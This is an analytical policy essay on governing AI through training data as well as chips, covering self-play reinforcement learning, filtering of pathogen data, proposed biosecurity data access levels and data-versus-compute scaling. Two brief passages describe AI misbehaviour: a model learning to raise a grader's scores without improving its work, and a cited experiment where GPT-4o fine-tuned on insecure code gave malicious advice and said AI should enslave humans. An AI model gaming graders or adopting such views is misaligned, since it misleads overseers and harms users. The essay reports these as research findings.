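By 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero had shown how well learning from self-generated experience could work in games. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, first learned from about 30 million positions in human games of Go. AlphaZero received only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and learned by playing against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading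 chess program, it won 155 games and lost 6.

AlphaZero learned from games it played against itself, without any human games, and nearly all the hardware went into producing that data. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to play the games and only 16 newer ones to train on them.

DeepSeek applied the same idea to a language model in R1-Zero, which it released in January 2025. The model made 16 attempts at each mathematics or programming problem, and software checked the final answers. DeepSeek then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

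advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right answer scores 1 against an average of 0.25, which gives it an advantage of about +1.7. Each wrong answer gets about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

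DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps of 32 problems each, and the model tried each problem about 16 times, making about 5.3 million attempts in total. It saw no worked solutions at this stage. This practice raised its AIME score to 71% in the first 8,000 steps.

### Doing without human tasks

People had still written or collected R1-Zero's problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a model write its own. The model alternated between setting small programming puzzles and solving them. For example, it had to predict what a program would output or work out which input had produced a given result. A Python interpreter, the software that runs such programs, checked that each puzzle was valid and marked the answers. The model earned a reward for setting puzzles that it solved only some of the time, with a larger reward the more often it failed. It earned nothing for setting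 puzzles that it always or never solved.

Zhao and colleagues started this process with a single trivial program. The average score of a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests. The best comparable model that had practised on human-chosen problems scored 1.8 points less. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

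Later projects have tried the approach on other kinds of work. In December 2025, Meta researchers published *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, which had one model plant bugs in real software and then repair them. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10.4 points. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) had a model write and answer questions that require a search engine, and the model matched or beat search agents trained on human-written questions.

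*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the outside marker. One copy of a model set mathematics problems, another answered each several times, and the most common answer counted as correct. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But as the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of these most common answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%, so the model was training on more of its own mistakes.

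### What still comes from people

All of these language models began with a base model pretrained on trillions of tokens, most of them from people. AlphaZero could start from random moves because every game of chess ends in a result, but a language model with random parameters would almost never produce a correct proof or a working program, so there would be almost nothing to reward.

The base model may account for more of the improvement than it seems to. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model that gained 29.1 points on a mathematics test with correct scoring and 21.4 points with scores assigned at random. Models from two other families gained little or nothing from random scores. Some of the training therefore brought out habits that Qwen had already learned in pretraining, and much of the research on self-generated data uses Qwen models.

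Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that its base model could not. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given enough attempts at each. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model for longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model could not solve however many tries it had. Longer training may explain the difference, but in both cases the model had to start from a capable base.

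People also supply most of the raw material for tasks. Meta's bug-planting model needed software that people had written, and Dr. Zero needed documents to search. Models can take over more of this work. Epoch AI notes that Moonshot used models to generate whole practice environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and marking criteria. A developer that can do the same relies less on vendors that sell environments.

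Scoring is harder to automate. A Python interpreter can mark a program, and a proof checker can mark a formal proof, but no program can reliably check whether a business strategy is sound or a legal argument will persuade a court. For such work, developers use other models as graders, usually with criteria written by experts, but the model being trained may learn to get higher scores without doing the work better. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek, one of the accused Chinese companies, had Claude grade answers against set criteria to provide scores for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning.

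### The chips that practice takes

A developer makes this data in its own data centre and doesn't need a publisher or vendor to supply it, so outsiders have little to look for except the chips.

DeepSeek later disclosed that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning had used 512 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, for about 198 hours. The total of 101,000 chip-hours was less than 4% of the 2.66 million used to pretrain the base model, well below the fifth that Epoch AI had estimated. At 10 kilowatts for every eight chips, the cluster would have drawn about 640 kilowatts, which an ordinary industrial site can supply. DeepSeek has published the base model's weights, so another developer could skip the pretraining.

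Frontier developers have used far more computing power. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, and could soon make up most of a frontier model's training compute. That July, xAI said it had run the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, on a cluster of 200,000 chips. A developer trying to match such a model through reinforcement learning alone would have trouble hiding the hardware, but improving a free base model at a single kind of task could take only a few hundred chips for a week or so. The developer might not need to collect any data if software can set and mark the tasks.

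## Small dangerous datasets

Software can check a model's attempts at programming tasks, but not its predictions about how a virus will behave in a living body. The right answers have to come from laboratory experiments, which require trained staff, special equipment and often strict safety precautions. Few institutions can run them. A small part of the resulting data could help someone make a disease more dangerous. Because the data is scarce and some of it is dangerous, biology is the strongest case for controlling data directly.

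Biological models learn from the sequences of units that make up DNA and proteins, much as language models learn from text. Researchers use these models to design drugs and study diseases. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's capabilities depend closely on the kind of data it was trained on. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of work by the US National Academies, notes that well-curated datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

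If an ability depends on particular data, a model trained without that data should lack the ability. Researchers have tested this on language models and biological models.

### Leaving knowledge out of a language model

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text per model. They trained one on unfiltered text and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

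Their filter began with a keyword search, which cleared more than 90% of the documents and flagged the rest. A small classifier could then put harmless ones back. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage of pretraining and removed only 4.96% there. The two-step filter used less than 1% as much compute as the training. Hausenloy and colleagues had worried about the cost of mandatory filtering, but starting with a keyword search avoids most of it.

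To measure the effect of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues used harmless questions on subjects that overlap with biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also added a harder format in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format, and worse than the unfiltered model on the remaining multiple-choice questions. Their scores on other academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension hardly changed.

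The researchers then trained the filtered models further on text about the missing subjects. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as safeguards that developers add after pretraining can withstand. Further training on unrelated text gave the models none of the missing knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much. It is less than a thousandth of the original training text and takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. They expect that anyone able to start such training could afford to continue it, so getting good data would be harder. The fairly harmless questions and documents they used had cost their makers more than $200,000. Dangerous material should take more expertise to assemble, though nobody has measured how much.

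These results are limited because the models were small and weaker than others of their size, and because a multiple-choice score does not measure whether a model could help someone do harm. The filtered models could still use the removed information if a user supplied it in the prompt, so filtering helps less when that information is easy to look up.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude or compliant. If so, filtering is unusually well suited to biological knowledge.

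### Evo 2's missing viruses

Evo 2 is a model that analyzes and generates DNA sequences. The Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* describes training it on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, from over 128,000 whole genomes and other genetic samples. The institute released the model's weights, code and training data. Nobody can supervise the users of a model released this way, so any safeguard has to be built in before release.

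The Evo 2 team left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. They did so to reduce the risk of misuse, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the finished model did poorly on prediction tasks involving human viruses. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left out viral proteins and saw a similar drop on virus-related tests.

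Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later tested such exclusions in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They found that the exclusions weaken a model in the intended area, but that the effect does not last once someone has both the model's weights and the missing data.

The exclusion is therefore only as effective as the controls on the data. Each developer also currently decides alone what to exclude. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, complained in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance and have to make their best guess.

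### Too small for a compute threshold

The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters. With 9.3 trillion nucleotides as its tokens, the training formula gives:

6 × 40 × 10^9 × 9.3 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

At the speed assumed earlier for frontier training, about 650 H100 chips could do that in 100 days. The total is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That threshold also applies to general-purpose models, and a model of DNA probably isn't one. Many specialised models are far smaller. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained had 3 billion parameters and processed about 315 billion tokens. That works out at 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which two H100s could do in 100 days.

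The US government anticipated this problem in its now-revoked executive order, which set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general one. That would have covered Evo 2 but not the protein model. It would also have relied on developers to report themselves, because a run of 10^23 FLOP needs only about 29 H100s for 100 days. Those fit in four servers and draw less than 40 kilowatts. If a regulator lowered the threshold further, it would soon be collecting reports from ordinary university laboratories whose models have nothing to do with dangerous viruses.

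Export controls on chips have the same problem, because they can hardly stop a determined buyer from getting or renting four servers. Gupta and colleagues object that size thresholds miss capable specialised models, and their objection is most serious here.

Chips still matter for the general models that help people use specialised ones. The research organisation RAND has been studying how AI agents could help people with less expertise do advanced biology, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Developing the best agents takes a lot of compute, and their makers can restrict what the agents do. Anthropic, for example, does not make protein design generally available in its most capable model.

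### Content and rarity instead of volume

Controlling pathogen data is plausible because the data has particular content that is hard to get elsewhere. The case for control hardly depends on developers needing too much data to hide, because a dangerous dataset may be tiny, and a model can learn from it without its developer collecting anything that an outsider would notice.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens, replacing the removed documents and repeating some text. The models had the same design and size, so training them also took the same compute. An inspector with exact token and FLOP counts could not have told which model had been trained on the sensitive material.

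Rare laboratory data also does better than web text on some of the properties that make chips controllable. Almost anyone can produce text, but only a limited number of laboratories experiment on dangerous viruses, and most of them depend on known funders and already follow safety rules. A government can therefore find the producers and set conditions before the data exists. It is also easier to keep others from getting the data, as long as the laboratory hasn't published it.

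A copy of a small dangerous dataset that leaves the laboratory is even harder to detect than a copy of a web corpus, because it is much smaller. Quantifying the data matters less, because a rule can name the kinds of data it covers and doesn't need a threshold in tokens.

Expert-built environments from vendors such as Mercor are also scarce, but a rival with enough money can hire experts and build its own. Replacing pathogen data takes a suitable laboratory as well as money. Models can't easily generate a substitute, because someone would still have to check their output against real organisms.

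Restricting rare, dangerous data will achieve much less if future models can learn the same abilities from plentiful, harmless data, a problem that Gupta and colleagues call derivation. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs data closely related to the ability it is to learn, but they acknowledge that several models already predict aspects of viral fitness from sequences alone. The results so far are mildly encouraging for control, since Maiwald and colleagues found that their models relied on data from the virus family in question and did not readily generalise from other families.

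### Five levels of access

In a February 2026 paper in *Science*, a group including Pannu and Bloomfield proposed a system of graded access to data. In a more detailed companion paper, Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name is borrowed from the safety levels of biological laboratories, but the two sets of levels do not correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main condition for access |
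|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not covered below, which is most of biology | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of who uses the data |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural forms | Screening in advance, with the strictest security |

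Each level keeps the safeguards of the one below and adds more. At level 1, the data's host would log downloads, limit how much one user can take and look for unusual activity. Level 2 would add hardware keys, along with hidden markers for tracing leaked copies. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that these markers don't yet reliably survive editing.

For levels 3 and 4, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved users bring their code to the data and the data stays in place. Staff or software check the results before users can take them out. Researchers could train a model there but could not take away the weights of one trained on highly hazardous data. Such an environment deals with the copy problem better than any contract, because users never receive a copy. Ukraine keeps control of its drone footage in much the same way.

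Health researchers already use such systems. OpenSAFELY, for example, lets researchers analyse patient records in England without exporting them. Nobody has shown that the approach works for large AI training runs, which would need a lot of secure computing power. But specialised models need little computing power, so a system with a few hundred chips could serve many projects.

The proposal would restrict an estimated 1% of biological data and leave the rest open, according to *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Pannu. The restrictions would apply only to new data, so existing public collections would stay as they are.

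Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the endorsement more loosely, as support for data controls from researchers at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. It is easier to agree that some data needs protection than to agree on which data belongs at level 3.

### Who would enforce the levels

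Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write rules specifying which virus families, measurements and amounts of data belong at each level. Before starting an experiment, the lead scientist would classify the data it would produce. An institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and the Board or a group of its members would review the most worrying cases. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

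The proposal gives this job to a new board rather than the obvious candidate, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), because Bloomfield and colleagues think a funder may not be objective about the risks of work it pays for. The NIH is the world's largest funder of basic research. Its rules also often bind only the institutions it funds, and a good deal of research on pathogens and biological models happens elsewhere. The Board's rules would bind private companies too.

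If Congress is slow, the NIH could start with conditions on its grants. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, an interview with Pannu and Bloomfield, presents grant conditions and a mandatory federal system as ways to enforce the levels. Grant conditions would be quick to introduce and would reach many university laboratories, but a privately funded company could ignore them.

Other groups have since made similar recommendations. In August 2026, the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* called for a federal office to oversee biological data, access controls based on the data's sensitivity, and more openness from AI developers about the biological data they use. A RAND publication that month recommended protecting sensitive datasets and biological tools. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, suggested tiered access to the data most open to misuse.

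Another approach is to control the finished tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the data levels with a January 2026 proposal from NTI|bio, the biosecurity programme of a US non-profit, to restrict access more tightly for riskier biological AI tools. The two would work well together, because restricting a tool does little if anyone can train a similar one on open data. Data restrictions are also of little use if a model trained on the restricted data is free to download.

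### Data that is already public

Much of the data at the lower levels is already on the internet, where nobody can recall it. Pannu accepts this but wants people to stop adding more. Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

The strength of this reply depends on whether the most useful data already exists. Guerra said in August that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, which suggests that there is still data worth protecting. Laboratories are also getting better at measuring many variants of a virus at once, so future datasets may be more informative than current ones. But every improvement in learning from existing sequences makes the public collections more useful. The controls would probably do the most good at levels 3 and 4, where the data is most expensive to produce.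 At level 1, they would mainly slow the growth of a large stock of public data.

Drug companies already keep much of their data private for commercial reasons. Guerra is more concerned about open data and tools, including those from universities and research institutes. The institutions with the strongest tradition of sharing would therefore have to change the most.

### The cost to legitimate research

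The people who most need data on dangerous viruses include those developing vaccines and treatments. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, considers how the levels would have worked early in the pandemic. Scientists around the world needed to study the new virus immediately, and few could have waited for a committee to approve their access.

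Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This exception is sensible, but officials would first have to recognise the outbreak, and in the earliest days they may have only a few unexplained cases and a partial sequence. The exception would have to take effect within hours, perhaps automatically, and any data people shared under it would remain available after it ended.

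Routine delays could do more damage over time. NIH committees already control access to human genetic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months to answer a request. Scientists have also complained of arbitrary decisions that are hard to appeal. The proposal's fixed deadlines and appeals are meant to prevent these problems. Its authors also want Congress to pay for a shared secure system so that small laboratories can comply, because the rules would otherwise favour large institutions.

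Leaving data out of models also has drawbacks. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), state-of-the-art AI uses all available data. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability from their filters, but they warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. A biological model trained on little data about human viruses is also less useful to a vaccine developer. Graded access could avoid this problem by letting approved researchers train a model on more data inside the secure system while everyone else uses the filtered one.

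Controls on data could even make it easier to release models openly. If the data needed to restore an ability removed by filtering is hard to get, a developer can publish the model's weights with less worry. Open models are very important to academic biology, so researchers would get something in return for the restrictions.

### Laboratories abroad

A laboratory in a country without such rules could publish data that an American laboratory has to protect. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. They hope for agreement because no country benefits from spreading these abilities. The United States also has some influence, since it generates most of the data at the higher levels, according to the interview with Pannu and Bloomfield.

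A government with its own virus laboratories could still produce the data in secret. Graded access would do little to stop it, just as rules on published research do little to stop a state weapons programme. An individual or small group would have much more trouble producing the data themselves. They might rent four servers and download a capable model, but they are unlikely to have a high-security laboratory and the skilled staff to run it.

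## Does the need for data add anything to the need for chips?

Every training run uses both data and computing power, so a government that already tracks chips gains from tracking data only if doing so reveals or stops a run that its chip controls would miss.

### Working out the data from the compute

A developer who wants the best model for a given compute budget has little choice about the amount of data. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute C settles the number of tokens D:

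D = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues used this relationship to estimate how much text OpenAI and Google had used for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which neither company had disclosed. Outsiders put the compute for these models at around 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 13 trillion tokens. If inspectors could do the same for any large run, they would not need to count the data separately.

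The estimate becomes less reliable when developers depart from 20 tokens per parameter, as most now do. If r is the number of tokens per parameter, the general formula is:

D = √(r × C ÷ 6)

The data requirement grows with the square root of r, so a developer who raises the ratio fivefold on the same compute budget needs only 2.2 times as much data. Extreme ratios still make a big difference. A run of 10^26 FLOP processes 18 trillion tokens at the textbook ratio, but about 180 trillion at the 1,900 tokens per parameter that Meta chose for Llama 3 8B. Repetition reduces the amount a developer has to collect, and four passes over the same data at the textbook ratio require only 4.5 trillion tokens. The range is probably narrower for the largest runs. Villalobos and colleagues note that developers near the compute frontier depart less from the textbook ratio, because doing so is expensive at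 that scale.

Estimating compute from data is harder still, because the result depends on r, the ratio of tokens to parameters, and not on its square root. Meta trained Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens each, but by the training formula the larger model took almost nine times as much compute. A regulator who can get only one of the two figures should therefore choose compute. Adding the token count would mainly reveal r, which often reflects how cheaply the developer wanted the model to run.

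### Four kinds of training run

The table gives an example of each combination of data and compute under two assumed rules. One covers any training run on more than 10 trillion tokens, and the other covers any run above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Data | Compute | Example | Rule that would cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much | Much | GPT-4: about 13 trillion tokens and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, by outside estimates | Both |
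| Little | Much | Grok 4's reinforcement learning: the model's own attempts at tasks, with about as much compute as its pretraining | Compute |
| Much | Little | Llama 3 8B: 15 trillion tokens and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Data |
| Little | Little | AlphaFold 2: protein data and under 10^23 FLOP | Neither |

For runs like GPT-4's, the token rule adds nothing except a second chance to notice a developer who has under-reported its compute.

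Like AlphaZero's training, Grok 4's reinforcement learning used little outside data and a lot of hardware. Even if its chips were only as fast as H100s, xAI's 200,000-chip cluster could pass 10^25 FLOP within days. The token rule might still cover Grok 4 because of the text used in its pretraining. It would not cover a developer who downloaded someone else's base model and did only the reinforcement learning, although that developer would need just as many chips for that step.

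A token rule would achieve little by covering models like Llama 3 8B, although it looks most useful for them because their compute is so far below the EU threshold (less than a tenth of it, for Llama 3 8B). The textbook ratio of tokens to parameters is supposed to give the lowest error for a given amount of compute, so a developer who uses a much higher ratio with the same methods and text should get a slightly weaker model from the same compute. Meta could have used the compute for Llama 3 8B to train a model with about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, which is close to Chinchilla and far below the token limit. That model should be slightly stronger than Llama 3 8B, and a regulator who thinks this amount of compute is too small to worry about has already accepted it.

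The one reason to care about small models with long training is that they need little computing power to run, so someone with few chips can run many copies or let one copy make many attempts at a problem. But a regulator worried about this would learn more from checking the finished model's size and testing it than from counting the tokens it was trained on.

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Sastry and colleagues use it to show that specialised models can escape compute rules. It took about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4, and would have been under even the 10^23 FLOP threshold that the US government once set for biological models. A token limit would not have covered it either, and a rule on the data's content would have come too late, because the protein structures it learned from were already public. A content rule can help with this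 kind of model only while few people have the data, as with new laboratory data on dangerous viruses.

### How much text is left

A token threshold thus adds very little to a compute threshold. A shortage of data might still give governments some control, even if they learn little from the amount of data in a run. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that the scarcity of good data creates "natural control points".

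The best-known estimate of the supply comes from Villalobos and colleagues, who started from about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is more than 400 trillion tokens. After adjusting for the poor quality of most web text and for training on the rest several times, they estimated the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

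In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated an 80% chance that developers would begin training models on the whole stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate. The date would come sooner if developers used much more data to improve small models. In 2022, they had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They moved the date later after other researchers found that carefully filtered web text could be better training data than books and scientific papers, and that models could learn from the same text several times. The size of the usable supply therefore depends on technique as well as on how much people have written.

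The forecast period has now begun, but there is no public sign that anyone has used up the stock. The largest known datasets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would now have around 60 trillion, a fifth of the estimated stock. Anthropic's recent figures also suggest that developers have plenty left. Most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which means at most 18 trillion tokens at the textbook ratio, or 59 trillion at 210 tokens per parameter. Neither calculation is conclusive, because leading companies disclose only that they used more than 10 trillion tokens.

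Good text is already scarcer than these totals suggest. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) write in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that data has replaced compute as the bottleneck, because developers now filter heavily and repeat their best sources. They consider the shortage worse in mathematics, computer code and less common languages. It will probably spread, because web text grows about 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold, according to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. At the standard ratio of training text to model size, that growth in compute doubles the need for text each year.

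### Using chips to stretch the text

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that a developer with plenty of chips and too little text can use the extra compute by making more passes over the text, training a larger model or changing the settings that discourage memorisation.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure what repetition is worth. One had 8.7 billion parameters and made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its error was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Across their experiments, the value of repeated text followed a simple curve:

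effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Here U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes over the same text are worth about 3.7 passes over fresh text, and 16 are worth about 10.5. No number of repeats can make the total worth more than 16 fresh passes.

Getting the most out of a small corpus can take an enormous amount of compute. When Muennighoff and colleagues limited themselves to 100 million tokens, they got the lowest error by using about 7,000 times as much compute as the textbook rule recommends for that much text. The extra compute went into a much larger model and many more passes over the text.

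Their curve leaves out the harm that too much repetition can do. A model that repeats the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else, which researchers call overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for overfitting that grows with the size of the model and the number of repeats. Their formula recommends larger models and fewer passes. To test it, they trained models on 500 million different tokens with 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Their formula recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, while Muennighoff and colleagues' recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes. The larger model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one.

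Kim and colleagues looked for the best result they could get from 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and so reduces overfitting. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, combined this way, reached an error that the standard method would have needed 3.75 times as much data to match. They estimate that this multiple would approach 5.17 with unlimited compute.

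A project like this could look tiny judging by its dataset and finished model. Our World in Data (2026) follows the usual convention of counting each piece of training data once, however often the model sees it, so the corpus would count as only 200 million tokens. The finished model can be small too. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the output of eight others and kept 83% of the benefit. Only a record of the chips' work would show how much compute the developer had used.

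Chips can replace only so much data, though. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that the benefit of repeating or paraphrasing text levels off, and sooner for larger models. At 20 tokens per parameter, the paper's formula implies that unlimited repetition can make a corpus worth about five times its size for a model with 600 million parameters, but only two and a half times for one with 7 billion. For the textbook model of 0.9 trillion parameters, the formula gives 1.2 times. That figure is very uncertain, because the largest model trained in the study had 600 million parameters. If the pattern holds, a frontier developer who runs short of text will get much less help from repetition than experiments on small models suggest.

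The developer could still make the model bigger without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains as large as those from a hundredfold increase in compute for a developer with enough text to keep to the textbook ratio of text to model size. After that, progress would level off unless researchers found better methods or new data.

### A finite supply that nobody controls

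These experiments suggest that a shortage of text at first makes developers want more chips. Bryant (2026) reaches a similar result in *Practical Scaling Laws* by putting a price on data. As data gets more expensive, the cheapest way to train a model shifts towards smaller corpora and more passes over them. A government that controls chips therefore gains influence when text runs short, at least until the extra compute stops helping.

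It is less clear that the shortage gives anyone control over the text. Scarcity usually helps a seller because buyers compete for a limited supply. But any number of developers can use the same public web text, so they do not have to compete for it, even if they want more than exists.

Owners of unpublished text are in a stronger position. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. A few companies control access to most of this text, and some of them are AI developers. Using people's private messages would be a serious breach of privacy, and much of the text is probably of poor quality. Even adding all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half at the growth rates they forecast.

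Paying people to write more text would cost too much for general pretraining. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. A project on that scale would be impossible to hide, but no developer is likely to attempt it when models can write text much more cheaply.

Control is more likely to work when data is scarce in a single subject. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) considers a developer who has plenty of general text but very little of one type. Withholding that type could hurt the developer, but other data can replace some of it. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code to ordinary text could double the effective amount of data, even when they tested the model only on ordinary language. Good text in one language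 can also partly make up for a shortage in another. These substitutes are least useful when a skill depends on specialist knowledge that few people have written down.

### Enough chips, but not enough expertise

Restricting expert-made data offers the best chance of holding back a developer that chip controls can no longer stop. For example, a Chinese company might have built or rented a large enough cluster but be unable to find people to make good training environments. If American vendors refused to supply the environments, the company could still train a model, but the model would probably be worse at the professional work those environments teach.

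The need for data would matter more if chip controls became less effective. If Chinese chip production grows quickly, as in one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, data could remain scarce for longer than chips. But China's data industry would also have had that time to improve.

Data and chip controls can also reinforce each other. Dagher cites the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, which finds that Chinese labs copy the outputs of American models partly because their own data industry is immature. Copying also frees their limited compute for other uses, so losing access to American models would leave them with less compute for those uses.

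A developer with plenty of chips needs less expert data. Kim and colleagues tested this by further training eight copies of a small Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and averaging their predictions. Together, the copies scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens. Some of the improvement came from better training settings, which the single model did not have. Even so, a rival who obtained a small part of a valuable collection might be able to make up for much of the rest with extra compute.

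Withholding expert data is therefore more likely to delay particular skills than to prevent a training run.

### What purchases could reveal

Orders for data might also give a government early warning of what a developer plans to build. A company that wants to improve its model at a certain job has to describe the job to the vendor, who has to find suitable experts. If a developer suddenly ordered thousands of difficult tasks in virology or computer hacking, an official who saw the order would have evidence of its plans that a chip order could not provide. The know-your-customer rules that Hausenloy and colleagues propose could give officials that information.

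Chip purchases usually give earlier notice of a project's scale than data orders do. Sastry and colleagues report that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets have had to wait months or years for large orders of computing hardware. Data orders can come much later, but they are better evidence of the project's purpose. They could also expose a specialised project that needs only a few chips, if the developer has to buy its data.

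Officials would have trouble interpreting many of these orders. A company may want virology questions to make its model more useful to doctors, or to check that the model refuses dangerous requests. Vendors make both tests and training material, and a developer could use either as the other. It could also divide a suspicious order among several vendors or hire its own experts. A developer that downloads public data or has a model write its tasks has no purchase to report.

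Purchase records would therefore work better as a reason to ask questions than as proof of wrongdoing. They may become more informative if text runs short. Villalobos and colleagues note that leading companies spend far more on compute than on data, but expect the opposite if data becomes the main bottleneck.

### Records of what a model learned

Even a complete record of a company's chips would not show what its models had learned. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) gives this as the main reason to combine controls on chips with controls on data, because compute shows that training took place, "though not on what data".

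The content of training data can matter a great deal even when the dataset is very small. Singhal cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a narrow collection of insecure code. The model then answered unrelated questions with malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. As with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, no one could have predicted this behavior from the FLOP total.

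Some governments already regulate the content of training data. China requires developers to get it from lawful sources, and the EU requires them to publish summaries of it. Singhal objects that enforcement depends too much on what developers say about themselves. Singhal proposes using canary tokens and dataset inference to get independent evidence, and having a national authority deal with violations and control developers' licences.

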